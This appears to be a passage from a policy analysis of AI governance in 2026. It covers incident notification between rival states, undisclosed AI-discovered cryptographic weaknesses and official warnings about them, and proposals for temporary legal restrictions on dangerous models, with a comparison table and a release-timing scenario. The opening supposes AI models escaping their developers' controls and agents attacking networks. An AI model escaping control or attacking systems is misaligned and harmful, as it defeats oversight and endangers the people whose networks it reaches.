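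But each side would have reasons to keep quiet about its worst incidents. Admitting that a model has escaped its controls shows a rival what the model can do and where its developer's security failed. A duty to notify would also be hard to enforce, because the other side can't easily discover an unreported incident.

The mechanism would not restrict any release or give either country access to the other's models. It does not include allies, so if the same agents attacked networks in Beijing and Canberra, China might get a formal warning while Australia relied on its ordinary contacts with Washington.

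### Undisclosed weaknesses in encryption

When officials and the companies met on 3 December, they also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They were apparently referring to unpublished discoveries. News reports often mentioned these together with a result Anthropic had published three days earlier.

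Anthropic's result concerns lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Some mathematical problems about lattices are so hard that cryptographers use them to protect data against future quantum computers. Two American standards depend on these problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Using unreleased Claude models, Anthropic found a quantum method that beats earlier ones, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys of the size used in practice, it is far slower than existing methods, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

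Outside experts agreed that the method posed no practical threat. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that attacking the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing, and a group of 21 independent cryptographers published its own assessment.

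On 2 December the NSA issued a much more urgent warning, saying that AI companies' discoveries presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal this was a different discovery from Anthropic's. The official would not name the companies that had reported it.

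The same day, a calmer joint statement by the NSA and two other American agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but did not identify which, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The White House's words on 3 December closely match this statement but fit Anthropic's paper poorly, because that paper's findings affect no system in use.

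The AI companies told the US government privately before the public heard anything. By the evening of 2 December, some other companies knew too. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal. Members of Congress knew less. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November two of them asked for a classified briefing on whether advanced AI could break encryption.

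It is unclear whether any ally was told before 2 December. Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU*, a Serbian summary of a Politico report, says EU governments were worried that Washington was not giving them full information. European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable facts. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europeans to get the key details late.

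The official reactions don't settle the question. On 3 December the European Commission shared the American assessment, and Germany's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to move promptly to quantum-resistant methods, according to Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, under which organisations are to finish their most important changes by 2031. It may have known enough not to be alarmed, or had no new information to act on. A private warning is quite possible, since Britain has shared signals intelligence with the NSA for decades.

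The US government had a good reason to tell few people. If attackers learn which method is weak, they can concentrate on it, and a spy agency may already have stored years of intercepted messages that it hopes to decrypt. Organisations can also act without the details. The companies publicly advised adopting post-quantum encryption as soon as possible, and a German ministry can follow that advice as easily as an American one.

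But changing encryption takes years, and a ministry with hundreds of systems must choose where to start. If it knew that the weakness affected one common method, it could first replace the systems that use that method, when it might otherwise spend a year on the wrong ones. The strongest case is therefore for a confidential warning to the few allied agencies that set those priorities, which already handle American secrets.

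None of the autumn's arrangements covers the disclosure of dangerous discoveries. The reported terms of the Accord don't require a company to tell anyone outside the company about them. Anthropic promised in June to keep the American government informed about jailbreaks and misuse, but made no similar promise to allies. A government can therefore be denied both the use of a model and knowledge of the discoveries made with it.

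Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to put AI at the top of the agenda when his country takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to Tiền Phong's *Cảnh báo mối đe dọa bảo mật từ AI* (2026). He told Parliament on 30 November that controls were necessary. The G20 includes China and the United States, so it could discuss warnings among a wider group than Pax Silica, but it is poorly suited to sharing secrets.

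### Proposals for a law

The companies and the administration's critics both wanted Congress to act. Anthropic had asked in June for a law on blocking unsafe models, and OpenAI planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

Both companies would benefit from clear rules, but so would almost everyone who depends on their models. The main objection is that large developers can afford tests that would strain small developers, and would have a lot of influence over what the tests require. A law could partly address this by covering only the most capable models, though the threshold would soon need updating.

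The Center for American Progress proposes giving the executive branch the power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, the courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These protections would apply whichever law the government used, so officials couldn't avoid them by sending another export control letter. They would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

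The Center cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. It adds that several senators have asked the administration about its unpublished framework.

A temporary power would have suited the events of June fairly well. Officials could have acted on Amazon's warning within hours, and Anthropic could have asked a judge whether weaker models did the same thing. But the proposal as it stands has at least four difficulties.

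Court review may come too late. The June ban lasted 18 days, and the one lawsuit against it ended without a ruling. A law would need to set a short deadline for a hearing. Otherwise, officials could impose a restriction, lift it just before the judge ruled, and impose another later.

Disclosure can also help attackers. If officials publish the jailbreak that worries them, more people will use it. They could instead publish the order, its legal basis and its end date, and show the judge the evidence in private. Customers would then know roughly why the product was withdrawn, but they could not check the facts themselves.

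The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* weakens a congressional override, because Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a measure that the president can veto, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. A stronger rule would make each restriction expire unless Congress voted to extend it, although a divided Congress might then let a justified one lapse.

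The fourth difficulty is that an order can't recall weights that a developer has already published, or bind a developer in Beijing.

The Center argues that the secret framework doesn't reassure allies, but the Center doesn't propose a right of access for them. Congress could create one, for instance by letting vetted hospitals and power companies in partner countries use a restricted model for defence. The AI Diffusion Rule's list of eighteen partners is one precedent. Poland complained about that list, which suggests that choosing the countries would cause considerable trouble.

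### The designs compared

The table compares the two most detailed proposals with the three arrangements already in use. "Open" means the proposal leaves the point undecided.

| | Review under the June order | Export control letter | White House Accord | Law Anthropic wants | Center for American Progress's temporary power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Developer, after talks with officials | Commerce Department | The company and its board committee | Government, under a statute | Executive branch, within limits set by Congress |
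| Evidence | Classified benchmark and government tests | Whatever Commerce accepts; it need not publish it | Internal checks and an outside audit | Technical facts | Open, but disclosure is mandatory |
| Time | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage with no limit | Immediate, with no fixed end | First dates are 31 December and 31 January | Open | Temporary; length open |
| Who can appeal | Nobody | The exporter, with little chance unless it claims a constitutional violation | Nobody | Open | Courts can review; Congress may override |
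| What allies receive | No right to use or test the model | Access only with a licence | Nothing | Open | Open |
| A rival's release | No published rule | Rival unaffected until it gets its own letter | No rule | Same rules for competitors | Open |

The last row of the table has the fewest entries, even though a rival's release can make a restriction pointless within a day. Both the Diffusion Rule and Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks took account of what other models could already do. A restriction on a whole model needs a similar test, so that officials have to reconsider it once the public can get a comparable model.

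### A rival one month behind

Suppose an American company, A, finishes a model on 1 March and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. Its competitor B, also American, will have a comparable model on 1 April. Both companies host their models and do not share the weights.

Under the June order, Company A can volunteer its model for review. If officials use the full 30 days, A's trusted partners get the model on 31 March. Meanwhile, A's auditor and board committee may check its safeguards, as the Accord requires, but they have no authority over Company B.

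The outcome then depends on whether B also volunteers. If it does, its partners wait until 1 May, and A's partners have a month to look for flaws before B's model reaches anyone outside the government. If B declines and releases its model to the public on 1 April, A's partners get a one-day head start, and A has given up a month of sales. A can foresee this in March, so it has a reason to ask for a shorter review or skip the review. Officials could threaten B with an export control letter, but then the process would no longer be voluntary.

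Suppose Congress fills in the missing details of the temporary power so that an order lasts 30 days, a judge must hear any challenge within ten days, and vetted defenders can use the model from the first day. If officials restrict A's model on 1 March, the defenders start work at once and have 30 days before the public gets it, instead of one day. If A thinks the officials are wrong, it can show a judge by 11 March that models already on sale do the same things.

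The order on A's model expires on 31 March, one day before B is ready. Officials could restrict B for 30 days too, which would be fair to A but protect hardly anyone, because A's model would already be on sale. If they let B go ahead, A's lead shrinks from a month to a day, and the next company in A's position has less reason to report what its model can do. One solution is a single order covering every model above the threshold and ending for all of them on the same date. Officials could then extend it to 30 April, so both companies would wait and the defenders would have 60 days.

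Even that order would lose its purpose if a foreign developer published a comparable open-weight model on 10 April. Officials would have to lift the order early, or American defenders outside the vetted group would lack a tool that any attacker could download.

A hospital in Warsaw would have no right to the model in either case. Under the June order, it would have to wait until the partner stage ended or B sold it a comparable model. Under the temporary power, it could sign up when the order expired, but so could anyone trying to break into its network.
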